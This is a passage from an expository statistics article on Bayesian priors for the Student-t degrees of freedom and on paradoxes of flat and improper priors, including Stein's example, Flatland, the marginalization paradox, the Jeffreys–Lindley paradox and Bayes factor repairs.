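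This prior suits someone who thinks the data are probably normal and wants protection against contamination. Simpson notes that an analyst who expects terrible data could derive a different prior in the same way, with the Cauchy distribution as the base model. Vehtari thinks the penalised complexity prior may be the best choice, but it requires numerical computation, so he recommends the gamma prior for Stan until someone programs that computation.

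### Jeffreys priors and a correction

Fonseca, Ferreira and Migon derived two Jeffreys priors for regression with t errors in 2008. One follows the full rule. The other, the independence Jeffreys prior, treats the regression coefficients as a separate block with a flat prior. Its density for ν is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\nu+3}}\;\sqrt{\psi'\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right)-\psi'\left(\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\right)-\frac{2(\nu+3)}{\nu(\nu+1)^{2}}}$$

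where ψ′ is the second derivative of ln Γ. To find how fast the tail falls, expand the terms under the second root in powers of 1/ν. The difference between the two ψ′ terms is 2/ν² + 2/ν³, with no 1/ν⁴ term. The last fraction is 2/ν² + 2/ν³ − 6/ν⁴. Subtracting leaves 6/ν⁴, and its square root is √6/ν². The tail does therefore fall as 1/ν², as Martins and Rue also report, and close to the normal model the prior is practically flat on 1/ν.

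At the other end, near ν = 0, the density rises like 1/√ν, which has a finite area there, so the prior for ν is proper. It still strongly favours very heavy tails, with about 74% of its mass below ν = 2 and 61% below ν = 1.

The 2008 paper stated that both priors give a valid posterior. Vallejos and Steel (2013), in *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors*, showed that the full rule never does. The two priors differ mainly in how they treat the scale: the independence version is proportional to 1/σ, and the full rule to 1/σᵖ⁺¹. The extra powers put more weight near σ = 0, where the likelihood for small ν has its spikes. Averaging over the coefficients close to an exact fit of p points leaves the integral

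$$\int_{0} \sigma^{(n-p)\nu - p - 1}\,d\sigma$$

which is finite only if ν is above p/(n − p). The full-rule prior gives positive density to every ν above zero, so the posterior is improper however large the sample is. Under the independence version the exponent is (n − p)ν − 1, and the integral is finite for every positive ν.

The mistake came from relying on a theorem that Fernández and Steel had proved only for priors proportional to 1/σ. Fonseca and colleagues published a correction in 2014, but other researchers had already used the prior. Earlier simulations with 30 observations had found that its 95% intervals for ν contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Vallejos and Steel suggest that the lack of a valid posterior may be the cause. When van der Merwe and colleagues fixed the centre and scale at their true values, the same prior for ν gave a valid posterior, and its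 coverage was close to that of the other priors.

### Reference priors and a discrete prior

A reference prior maximises the information the data are expected to add, and it depends on how the analyst groups the parameters and ranks their importance. For the t regression, He and colleagues found six reference priors besides the independence Jeffreys prior. Wang and Yang had concluded in 2016 that the ones they derived all gave improper posteriors. He and colleagues proved that these priors, and two more, give proper posteriors as long as n is greater than p + 1. The remaining two treat the coefficients and the scale as one block. Like the full Jeffreys rule, they are proportional to 1/σᵖ⁺¹ and give improper posteriors.

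Villa and Walker (2014), in *Objective Prior for the Number of Degrees of Freedom*, avoid the plateau by treating ν as a whole number and cutting off the range where the t distribution becomes practically normal. Villa and Rubio explain that the maximum is usually 30, which represents the normal distribution itself. Each value of ν gets a weight of exp(D) − 1, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its distribution to the nearest other one allowed. A value therefore gets more weight if leaving it out would lose more information.

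Using the divergences that Villa and Rubio list, this rule gives ν = 1 about 6 times the weight of ν = 2 and about 1,100 times the weight of ν = 10. They justify restricting ν to whole numbers on the grounds that data can barely distinguish nearby values. The divergence between ν = 10 and ν = 11 is about 0.0001 per observation, so it takes more than 9,000 observations to change the log likelihood ratio by 1.

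The next table applies the earlier evidence, a likelihood three times its plateau value below 30, to the continuous priors.

| Prior for ν | Prior probability that ν is below 2 | Prior probability that ν is above 30 | Posterior probability that ν is below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 100 | 2% | 74% | 51% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 18% | 5% | 98% |
| Gamma, shape 2 and rate 0.1 | 2% | 20% | 92% |
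| Independence Jeffreys | 74% | 3% | 99% |
| Penalised complexity, 30% below 10 | None (ν is above 2) | 31% | 87% |

A real likelihood would discount the smallest values of ν, because the distributions with ν = 1 and ν = 5 differ enough to be distinguished with a modest sample. Prior mass below 2 therefore often does little harm. Prior mass above 30 matters more, since samples of ordinary size can't correct it.

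In simulations, each prior does best for the values of ν to which it gives more weight. Van der Merwe and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of 30 observations for each whole value of ν from 1 to 25, with the centre and scale known. For true values from 1 to 10, the typical error of the posterior median was 59% of ν under the best reference prior and 72% under an exponential prior with mean 10. For values from 11 to 25, the exponential prior did better, with an error of 44% against 51%. The formal priors' intervals were on average two and a half to three times as long as the exponential prior's. The exponential prior's intervals contained the true value about 99% of the time for ν of 4 or more, but less than 95% for ν of 3 or less.

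He et al. found the same pattern for the Villa–Walker prior, which beat the reference priors only for large ν. Its 95% intervals almost always contained the true value when ν was large, but did so less than 95% of the time when ν was small. They recommend the reference priors if there is evidence that the errors follow a t distribution.

### Estimating ν by maximum likelihood

Many analysts estimate ν by maximum likelihood to avoid choosing a prior, but the plateau affects their estimates too. If the standardised residuals from an ordinary normal regression have an average fourth power below 3, the value for a normal distribution, the sum in the earlier approximation is negative. The curve then rises towards the plateau from below, so infinite ν is at least a local maximum. More than half of all samples from a normal distribution meet this condition.

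Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Student's T*, compared four ways of estimating ν in a regression: ordinary maximum likelihood; an adjusted likelihood, which corrects for having estimated the coefficients and the scale; the posterior mode under the independence Jeffreys prior; and a similar hybrid that gave nearly the same results. They simulated regressions with 1 to 80 predictors and ran every combination of settings until they had 500 successful fits. The table gives each method's root mean squared error when the true ν was 2 and there were 300 observations.

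| Number of predictors | Maximum likelihood | Adjusted likelihood | Posterior mode, independence Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 1.45 | 0.58 | 1.46 |
| 80 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 1.68 |

With few predictors, the methods perform equally well. With 60 predictors, the average maximum likelihood estimate of ν was 0.62, and with 80 it was 0.32. Ng and colleagues describe the likelihood as numerically unstable near these estimates, and the spikes at small σ are a likely explanation. With 80 predictors and 300 observations, the likelihood is unbounded for every ν below 80/220, or about 0.36, and the average estimate of 0.32 is in that range.

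The posterior mode did no better, even though the independence Jeffreys prior gives a valid posterior. The joint posterior density has the same spikes as the likelihood, so searching for its highest point leads to them. Averaging over the coefficients and scale would have removed the spikes, but Ng and colleagues compared only Bayesian estimates found by maximisation.

The main study used large samples because smaller ones caused too much trouble. In extra simulations with 100 observations and a true ν of 2, the optimisation failed in 3.4% of runs with 40 predictors and 66.8% of runs with 60. The failed runs that were examined had 60 predictors and maximised the adjusted likelihood, so these rates don't describe ordinary maximum likelihood. In those runs, the optimiser worked with 1/ν and came so close to zero that its next step tested a negative value. The program treats negative values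 as impossible, so the optimiser stopped with an error.

Ordinary maximum likelihood fails less visibly. In the examples Ng and colleagues plotted, the optimiser reported success but returned a value that wasn't at the highest point on the likelihood curve. With 60 predictors and 100 observations, the likelihood is unbounded for every ν below 1.5, not far from the true value of 2. The adjusted likelihood also gave poor estimates in some runs that converged. With 40 predictors, 26% of the converged runs gave estimates above 10.

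Anyone who estimates ν by maximum likelihood should plot the likelihood instead of relying on the software's report of convergence, especially when there are many predictors relative to the number of observations. Estimates improve slowly as the sample grows. With 4,500 observations and a true ν of 10, every method still had a typical error of about 1.5.

A poor estimate of ν does less harm to the regression coefficients, which are usually the quantities of interest. Ng and colleagues simulated errors with ν = 2 for a classic set of 21 measurements from a chemical process. Fixing ν at 3 gave slightly more accurate coefficients than fixing it at the true value of 2. When they expanded the data to 210 observations and the model to 120 coefficients, the best fixed value was 7, because a model with so many coefficients fits the extreme observations more closely and leaves residuals that look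 closer to normal.

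## Valid posteriors that contradict the sampling probabilities

A flat prior can give a proper posterior for every possible data set and still put high probability on statements that are usually false in repeated sampling, whatever the parameter's true value. Checking that the posterior is proper is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

### A hundred means and the sum of their squares

Charles Stein published the classic example in 1959. There are 100 unknown means, θ₁ to θ₁₀₀, and one normally distributed observation of each, with standard deviation 1. The analyst wants to estimate the sum of the squared means, T = Σθᵢ², and gives each mean a flat prior.

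The posterior of each mean is normal, centred on its observation yᵢ with standard deviation 1. The square of such a quantity has mean yᵢ² + 1 and variance 2 + 4yᵢ². Write W for the sum of the squared observations. For m means, the posterior of T then has

$$E(T \mid y) = W + m, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(T \mid y) = 2m + 4W$$

*Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) gives the equivalent result for the average of the squares. Noise makes the expected value of yᵢ² equal to θᵢ² + 1, so W is on average T + m. A sensible estimate of T would subtract m from W, but the flat priors add another m.

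If T is 100, W is about 200, and the posterior of T has a mean of about 300 and a standard deviation of about 32. The true value is more than six standard deviations below the posterior mean. The table shows how the problem grows with the number of means when their average square is 1 and W equals its expected value.

| Number of means | True T | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Error, in posterior standard deviations |
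|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 20 |

The flat priors on the individual means jointly favour large values of T. The sets of 100 means for which T is below t fill a ball of radius √t in 100 dimensions, whose volume is proportional to t⁵⁰. Doubling t multiplies the volume by 2⁵⁰, so the prior odds that T is between 100 and 200, rather than below 100, are about 10¹⁵ to 1. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors*, credit Bradley Efron with pointing out in 1973 that very wide normal priors have the same effect, even though they are proper.

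A prior that is flat on T itself, with every direction in the 100 dimensions equally probable, gives T a posterior mean of almost exactly W − m + 4, which is 104 when W is 200. It also shrinks the estimates of the individual means, multiplying each observation by about 1 − 98/200 = 0.51. This factor is the one in the James–Stein estimator of 1961:

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{m-2}{W}\right) y_i$$

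Berger (2024) recounts in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* that James and Stein shocked statisticians by proving that this estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than the observations whenever there are at least three means. In the example with T = 100, the expected error is about 51, compared with 100 for the observations, which are also the flat prior's posterior means. Berger finds the result puzzling when the means are unrelated. For example, a company statistician might have one measurement each of a production process, employees' health and a department's financial return. It isn't clear that the estimate of one should depend on the other two, even if the company cares about the total error.

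The prior that is flat on T fails for other quantities. Suppose all 100 means equal 1 and the analyst wants their plain sum, which is 100. Flat priors on the means give a posterior centred near 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The prior flat on T gives one centred near 51 with about the same standard deviation. Bhadra and colleagues recommend a family of priors that shrink small observations heavily and leave large ones almost unchanged. These suit problems where most of the means are zero and a few are large.

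Stein was criticizing Fisher's fiducial method, which gives the means the same distribution as flat priors do, and the intervals in his example could have coverage close to zero. Plante (1984), in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example*, showed that coverage alone doesn't determine how much to trust a particular interval, because in large enough samples the same set of values lies inside one confidence procedure with coverage near 0 and another with coverage near 1. Plante's result weakens the coverage objection but doesn't explain the prior odds of 10¹⁵ to 1.

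### Strong inconsistency

In Stein's example, the error becomes negligible when T is very large. At T = 10 million, the excess is 200 and the posterior standard deviation is about 6,300. In other problems the discrepancy never becomes negligible. A posterior is strongly inconsistent if the posterior probability of some event exceeds its sampling probability (its probability given the true parameter value) by a fixed margin for every data set and every parameter value.

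Fraser, Monette and Ng gave an example in 1985. The parameter θ can be any positive whole number. The observation x is 2θ, 2θ + 1 or [θ/2], each with probability 1/3, where [θ/2] is θ/2 rounded down, except that [1/2] is 1. If θ is 5, x is 10, 11 or 2.

Suppose x is 5. It could have come from θ = 2, by doubling and adding 1, or from θ = 10 or 11, by halving. Each of these gives x = 5 with probability 1/3, so a flat prior on θ gives each a posterior probability of 1/3. The event that x came from halving, x = [θ/2], has sampling probability 1/3 for every θ, but its posterior probability is 2/3 for every x except 1, where it is 1. An analyst who always guesses that θ is [x/2] is right at least two-thirds of the time, but the flat posterior gives that guess a probability of only 1/3.

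The contradiction arises because a flat prior on θ induces an uneven prior on the number of binary digits in θ. Doubling a number adds a binary digit and halving it removes one. There are twice as many numbers with each extra digit, so the flat prior gives four times as much total weight to numbers one digit longer than x as to numbers one digit shorter. A prior that gives every length the same total weight makes the posterior agree with the sampling probabilities, and A then has posterior probability 1/3 when x is above 1.

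### Flatland

Mervyn Stone's Flatland paradox of 1976 has the same structure. Someone tosses a four-sided die, with faces a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, an unknown number of times and writes down the results. Whenever a face follows its inverse, the two cancel. The resulting record is the unknown path θ. One more toss, under the same rule, produces the observed path x.

Unless θ is empty, the last toss cancels a symbol with probability 1/4. But a nonempty x can come from x without its last symbol, or from any of three paths that are one symbol longer and lost that symbol in the last toss. A flat prior on paths makes these four equally probable given x, so the posterior probability of a cancellation is 3/4. If x is empty, the probability is 1.

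Druilhet (2017), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, traces the discrepancy to path lengths. There are 4 × 3ˡ⁻¹ paths of length l, so a flat prior on paths gives length k + 1 nine times as much weight as length k − 1. The odds of a cancellation are 1 to 3 under the sampling model and 3 to 1 under the posterior, a difference of the same factor of nine. A prior that is flat on length, and then on the paths of each length, gives the correct odds of 1 to 3 for paths x of length 2 or more. This prior is also improper, so the flat prior's infinite total mass can't be the whole explanation.

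Jaynes blamed a different step. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter, he argues that the problem is undefined until the analyst says something about the number of tosses. If there were n tosses in all and the final path has length y, the probability that the last toss cancelled is

$$\frac{n-y}{2(n-1)}$$

With 101 tosses, this gives 25% for a path of 51 symbols and 40% for a path of 21 symbols. Jaynes holds that the two sides of the paradox use different prior information, since equal weights on sequences of tosses are very unequal weights on paths. Druilhet finds this an unnecessary complication. The experiment can be changed so that cancellation is impossible before the last toss. The length of θ is then the number of tosses, and the flat prior on paths still gives 3/4.

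### Why a proper prior can't do this

With a proper prior, the overall probability of an event equals both the average of its sampling probabilities over the prior and the average of its posterior probabilities over the data that the prior and model predict. For the event A in the whole-number example, the first average is at most 1/3 and the second is at least 2/3, so no proper prior can produce these probabilities. Under the improper flat prior, neither average exists, because the weights add up to infinity.

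A gambler can exploit the discrepancy without knowing θ. Suppose a statistician sees x and then sells tickets at prices that match the flat posterior. A ticket that pays $1 if A is false costs 33 cents, or nothing when x is 1. A is false two-thirds of the time, whatever θ is, so the gambler gains at least 33 cents per ticket on average.

In *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors* (2004), Eaton and Freedman prove that strong inconsistency is equivalent to the existence of such a betting scheme, known as a Dutch book. The gambler has a positive expected gain for every parameter value but can lose on individual tosses. In Bruno de Finetti's original version, which people often use to argue against non-Bayesian methods, the bookmaker loses every time. Eaton and Freedman doubt that gambling has much to do with applied statistics, since few statisticians bet on their analyses. But the 33 cents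 also measure how wrong the posterior is over repeated use, which matters to people who never bet.

### The marginalization paradox

In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that two analysts who handle the same problem in apparently equivalent ways can disagree if one of them uses an improper prior. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, they give a short example. An uncalibrated instrument measures two exponentially distributed quantities, X with rate θφ and Y with rate φ. The parameter of interest, θ, is the ratio of the mean of Y to the mean of X. The rate φ depends on the instrument's unknown units.

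The first analyst has a proper prior π(θ) and puts a flat prior on φ. Integrating φ out gives

$$p_1(\theta \mid x, y) \propto \pi(\theta)\int_0^\infty \theta\varphi^2 e^{-\varphi(\theta x + y)}\,d\varphi \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,\frac{\theta}{(\theta+z)^3}, \qquad z = \frac{y}{x}$$

The answer depends on the data only through the ratio z. The second analyst therefore looks only at z, whose density θ/(θ + z)² doesn't involve φ. With the same π(θ), Bayes' theorem gives

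$$p_2(\theta \mid z) \propto \pi(\theta)\,\frac{\theta}{(\theta+z)^2}$$

The two posteriors differ by a factor of 1/(θ + z). The second analyst can't remove this factor by choosing another prior for θ, because the factor also depends on z.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether θ is 1 or 10, and both analysts know this. If z is 3.16, the first analyst gives θ = 1 a probability of 76%, and the second gives it 50%. Averaged over all the data this set-up produces, the second analyst's probability for θ = 1 is exactly 50%, which matches the coin. The first analyst's average is 64%, whatever the value of φ.

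Jaynes denied that this was a paradox. He argued that the two analysts should reach different conclusions because the first has prior information about φ that the second ignores. For a prior on φ proportional to φ⁻ᵏ, the first analyst's exponent is 3 − k, so the two agree only if k is 1. That value gives the Jeffreys prior for a scale, which is flat on ln φ. Jaynes took the agreement as further evidence that this prior represents ignorance. He also pointed out that with a proper prior on φ the first analyst's answer depends on y as well as z, so the second analyst has no reason to discard y.

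The flat prior on φ is informative, as Jaynes says, but this doesn't explain the 64%. Any proper prior on φ that is independent of θ would give an average of exactly 50%, so no genuine information about φ leads to the first analyst's conclusions. Stone and colleagues offered to make a long series of bets, using simulated values of θ and z, against anyone who trusted that analyst's posterior.

In *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, one of his two replies, Timothy Wallstrom objects to the first analyst's claim that an answer computed from x and y but depending only on z must also be the answer given z alone. This step cancels a factor from the top and bottom of a fraction, which is valid with a proper prior because the factor is finite. With an improper prior the factor is infinite, and cancelling infinities is invalid even in ordinary arithmetic.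 He concludes that the paradox discredits this step but not improper priors in general.

### Two ways to take a limit

In *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes’ Law* (2007), Wallstrom argues that the dispute is about what it means for an improper prior to be a limit of proper ones. Jaynes, like Jeffreys, kept the data fixed and widened the prior. Stone averaged the difference between the posteriors from the proper and improper priors over the data that each proper prior predicts, and required that average to shrink to zero.

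In the instrument example, if we replace the flat prior on φ with a proper exponential prior, λe^(−λφ), and let λ shrink, the posterior for fixed x and y approaches the first analyst's answer. But the approximation is good only if x/λ is large, and a smaller λ makes large rates φ more probable, which tends to make x smaller. The distribution of x/λ is the same for every λ, so the approximation never improves on average. A sequence of gamma priors that approaches 1/φ does lead to the second analyst's answer, both for fixed data and on average.

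Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié turn this into a general result. They measure the difference between two posteriors by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Suppose the flat prior's posterior gives some event a probability of at least β for every data set, while its sampling probability is at most α for every parameter value, with β above α. Take any proper prior and average over the data it predicts:

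- The proper posterior's average probability for the event equals the average sampling probability, so it is at most α.
- The flat prior's posterior gives the event an average probability of at least β.
- The average distance between the two posteriors is therefore at least β − α.

The bound is 1/3 for the whole-number example and 1/2 for Flatland. It holds for every proper prior, however wide, so an analyst can't defend a strongly inconsistent posterior as a good approximation to the posterior from a very wide proper prior.

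In Flatland, the approximation breaks down for data near the maximum length. Druilhet replaces the flat prior on all paths with a uniform prior on paths of up to M symbols. Because the number of paths triples with each extra symbol, about two-thirds of them have the maximum length. About two-thirds of the data then have length M or M + 1, and for these the proper posterior gives probability 1 to no cancellation, while the flat prior gives it 1/4. The two posteriors agree for the other third of the data, which have length 1 to M − 1. The average distance between them is therefore about 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, the smallest value the bound allows.

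Druilhet's earlier paper defends the fixed-data limit for analysts who treat θ as a fixed unknown and the prior as a tool for inference. They don't believe the prior generated θ, so the data it predicts are irrelevant. This position is coherent, but the sampling probabilities still apply to a fixed θ, and the analyst reports a probability of 3/4 for an event that happens a quarter of the time. Druilhet agrees that the flat prior is the wrong choice there.

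### Which flat priors pass

A flat prior on a normal mean passes this test. Truncating the prior to the range from −L to L, measured in standard errors, noticeably changes the posterior only for data near the two ends. The average distance between the truncated and flat posteriors is about 0.56/L, which shrinks to zero as L grows. The table compares this with other flat priors.

| Flat prior on | Data | Fixed gap between posterior and sampling probability |
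|---|---|---|
| A normal mean | Any number of observations, σ known | None |
| ln σ | Any number of observations, mean known | None |
| σ | Ten observations, mean known | 0.095 |
| A ratio | An estimate of its logarithm with standard error 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Whole numbers | One observation, Fraser, Monette and Ng's example | 0.33 |
| Paths | One observation, Flatland | 0.50 |

The third row shows Stan's default prior for a noise level σ, which is flat. With ten observations, σ exceeds its posterior median in 40% of samples, whatever its true value, although the posterior probability that it does is 50%. The gap shrinks to about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 observations, so in practice the prior is a small problem.

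The fourth row reuses the death-rate ratio with an estimated logarithm of 1.40. A flat prior on the ratio has density proportional to e^θ in the log ratio θ. Multiplying the likelihood by e^θ moves the centre of the posterior up by the squared standard error, from 1.40 to 1.76, which raises the median ratio from 4.06 to 5.8. The true ratio lies above the estimate in half of all samples, but the posterior always gives this a probability of 73%. Anyone who puts a flat prior on a ratio is using this exponential prior, which Wallstrom takes from Stone as an illustration and says nobody would use in practice.

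Stone found that when a problem has a group of symmetries, such as shifts or changes of unit, the posterior can be a limit in his sense only if the prior is a particular one determined by the group, called its right Haar measure, and the group is amenable. Roughly, a group is amenable if it has large finite regions whose edges are a negligible part of the whole. A long interval on a line is such a region, but the paths in Flatland have none, because most of any large collection of paths lies at its edge.

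Wallstrom concludes that improper priors are safe in their common uses, for a location or a scale, but not in most of their uses in multivariate analysis. Eaton and Freedman's main example is the Jeffreys prior for the covariance matrix of several normal variables. With one variable, this prior is flat on ln σ and is safe. With five variables and ten observations, a 95% prediction interval for the first variable in the next observation contains the variable's value 99% of the time, whatever the true covariances.

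Whether an improper prior passes can depend on how the analyst widens the proper priors that approximate it. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié consider a normal mean with a prior proportional to 1 + e^θ. Truncating it to the range from −n to n fails, because nearly all the mass lies near the upper end. Truncating it to the range from −e²ⁿ to n succeeds, because the long flat stretch on the left then holds most of the mass. This disproves a conjecture that every way of truncating a prior gives the same result. They also construct a prior that has no inconsistency but still fails under a stricter measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

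The prior 1 + e^θ also has a milder defect called weak inconsistency. The posterior probability of some event exceeds its sampling probability for every data set and every parameter value, but the gap can be arbitrarily small. Stein's 100 means are another example. The probability that T exceeds W is always above ½ under the flat posterior and always below ½ under the sampling model, and both approach ½ as the totals grow. The flat prior on the means passes the test because wide truncated priors predict totals so large that an excess of 200 doesn't matter.

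This does not help an analyst whose data give W = 200. A normal prior with standard deviation 1,000 on each mean is proper and has neither kind of inconsistency, but it also gives a posterior mean of about 300 for T. Under that prior, the expected value of W is about 100 million.

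## Flat priors in model comparison

A prior so wide that it hardly affects an estimate can still determine whether an analysis finds an effect. Widening the normal prior on the logarithm of the death-rate ratio from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 moved the posterior median only from 4.03 to 4.06. But in a test of whether the two treatments differ, the same widening multiplies the odds of no difference by about 100.

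Bayesians compare two models with the Bayes factor, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the prior odds between the models by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. A prior that spreads its weight over parameter values that fit the data badly gives its model a low marginal likelihood. A low marginal likelihood doesn't matter in estimation, where it is only a constant that normalizes the posterior.

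### Testing for zero effect

Suppose an estimate b has standard error s, and let z = b/s. One model fixes the effect at zero. The other gives it a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation A. Before the data, the first model expects b to be normal with variance s², and the second expects variance s² + A². Dividing the first density by the second at the observed b gives the Bayes factor in favour of no effect:

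$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+\frac{A^{2}}{s^{2}}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{z^{2}}{2}\cdot\frac{A^{2}}{A^{2}+s^{2}}\right)$$

As A grows, the exponential approaches exp(−z²/2), but the square root keeps growing in proportion to A. For z = 2.5 (two-sided p = 0.012), the results are as follows.

| Prior variance, as a multiple of s² | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect, from even prior odds | 95% interval for the effect if there is one, in standard errors |
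|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 23% | −0.1 to 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 31% | 0.5 to 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 81% | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 44 | 98% | 0.5 to 4.5 |

The interval hardly changes after the second row, while the Bayes factor rises almost a hundredfold. A normal prior centred on zero gives at most 5.5 to 1 in favour of an effect here, reached when the prior's width is about 2.3 standard errors.

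The formula depends on A and s only through their ratio, so adding observations, which shrinks s, has the same effect as widening the prior. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) sets A equal to the standard deviation of one observation. With that choice, 16,818 observations and z = 1.96, a significance test rejects zero at the 5% level, but even prior odds lead to a 95% posterior probability that the effect is zero. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Lindley's 1957 article. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2022) shows that Jeffreys had described it repeatedly from 1935 on.

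Proper flat priors cause the conflict too. If a coin lands heads 5,125 times in 10,000 tosses, z is again 2.5, and a flat prior on the chance of heads gives odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) has an example where the p-value is about 0.0003 but the Beta(½, ½) prior still favours the null model.

### The arbitrary constant

Lindley's article gave the effect a uniform prior over an interval but left the interval's length out of the formula, as the statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out the same year. A uniform prior over an interval of length I has density 1/I, so the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is proportional to I, which Bartlett said made the result "much more arbitrary". If the interval is the whole real line, I is infinite, and so is the support for no effect, whatever the data. Bartlett called that a "silly answer".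 Jeffreys had already written in 1935 that with an unlimited range, no number of observations could establish a difference.

An analyst who skips the limit and puts an improper flat prior of height c directly into the formula has a different problem. For a normal estimate, the result is

$$B_{01} = \frac{e^{-z^{2}/2}}{c\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

A flat prior on an effect has a constant density c, which cancels in the posterior. It does not cancel when we compare a model that has the effect with one that doesn't, because c appears only in the first model, and no value of c is correct. Leaving the prior out of the formula amounts to setting c = 1, which makes the result depend on the units. Suppose a treatment makes children 2.5 mm taller on average, with a standard error of 1 mm. Setting c = 1 gives odds of 57 to 1 in favour of an effect if height is measured in millimetres, but 17.5 to 1 against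 one if it is measured in metres.

Taking a limit of proper priors doesn't supply the missing constant. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, point out that the marginal likelihood under ever wider uniform priors goes to zero, not to the area under the likelihood. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié describe the same thing in terms of priors. If a prior puts a fixed share of its mass exactly at zero and spreads the rest over a normal distribution of growing variance, the mass of the normal part in any bounded region goes to zero. The prior then converges to a point mass at zero, and so does the posterior for any observation.

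### When the constant cancels

An improper prior causes no problem in a comparison if both models use it for the same parameter, because its arbitrary constant c appears in both marginal likelihoods and cancels. Competing regression models usually share an intercept and a noise level σ. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) uses the density c/σ for these two parameters in every model and puts proper priors on the coefficients that only the larger model has. Martino and Llorente also allow a shared improper prior when the models differ only in the value of a tuning parameter, as when an analyst chooses hyperparameters by marginal likelihood.

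The parameter under test can't be treated this way. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) tests whether the precision of a normal distribution (one divided by its variance) equals a given value when the mean is unknown. The mean's constant cancels, but the precision's constant remains because only one model estimates the precision.

A shared parameter also has to mean the same thing in both models. Suppose we compare a normal model of incomes with a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of income is normal. Both have a mean μ and a spread σ, with the prior c/σ. Switching the data from dollars to cents multiplies the Bayes factor for the normal model by 100, because μ is an amount of money in the normal model and a logarithm in the lognormal one.

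In a test of zero effect, there is a good argument for using the same constant c in both models' prior c/σ on the noise level σ. Suppose there is a single observation y, and the prior on the effect is symmetric about zero with a width proportional to σ. Both models then have marginal likelihood c/(2|y|), so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. That is the right answer, because one observation can't separate an effect from noise of unknown size. *Restricted type II maximum likelihood priors on regression coefficients* (Peña and Berger, 2019) lists this property, called null predictive matching, among criteria for model-selection priors.

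Kass and Wasserman add that the prior on a shared parameter hardly matters if the shared and tested parameters are independent in the prior and orthogonal, which means that the Fisher information matrix has no terms linking them. In a regression, Peña and Berger make these parameters orthogonal by centring the predictors, so that the intercept is the average outcome in both models. The prior on the tested parameter matters as much as before.

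### Repairs to the Bayes factor

Several methods replace the arbitrary constant with something definite. The table applies them to z = 2.5 for roughly normal observations with a known standard deviation σ. Values below 1 favour an effect.

| Method | Bayes factor for no effect, 100 observations | The same, 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-information prior | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic average | 0.63 | 6.2 |
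| Fractional, using 1/n of the likelihood | 0.45 | 4.4 |
| Fractional, using 1/10 of the likelihood | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Leave-one-out prediction | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A unit-information prior is a normal prior that holds as much information as one observation, so here its standard deviation is σ. Kass and Wasserman found that it gives nearly the same result as the Schwarz criterion (BIC), which needs no explicit prior. The prior's width depends on the noise, which is a poor guide to which effects are plausible. In the survey of attractive parents, the prior has a standard deviation of about 180 percentage points, even though a difference between two percentages can't exceed 100 points.

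Peña and Berger object that priors centred on the null model can favour it unduly. They simulated ten observations of an outcome that depended equally on two predictors. When the predictors had a correlation of −0.9, the unit-information prior gave the true model an average posterior probability of 0.98. When the correlation was 0.9, the average fell to 0.61, because the prior then gives more probability to coefficients with opposite signs. BIC gave over 0.99 in both cases, but it behaves like a prior centred on the estimate, which they think favours the larger model too much.

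James Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor uses a minimal training sample, just enough data to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior. That posterior no longer contains c, and it serves as the prior for the rest of the data. In this example one observation is enough, but the result depends on which one. With 100 observations, training on a value of 0 gives 2.3 to 1 for an effect, and training on a value two standard deviations from 0 gives 3.2 to 1 against. The method therefore averages over all possible training samples, and the analyst has to choose which kind of average to use. The arithmetic mean of the odds for an effect is 1.6 to 1, and the geometric mean is 1.3 to 1. The arithmetic version is also very close to an ordinary Bayes factor with a normal prior of variance 2σ², so the noise variance sets the width of that prior too.

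Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor replaces the training sample with the whole likelihood raised to a small power f. Here the result is exp(−(1 − f)z²/2)/√f, which doesn't depend on c or on a choice of training observations. But the choice of f affects the result, as the width of the prior does. With 100 observations, changing f from 1/100 to 1/10 raises the odds for an effect from 2.2 to 1 to 5.3 to 1.

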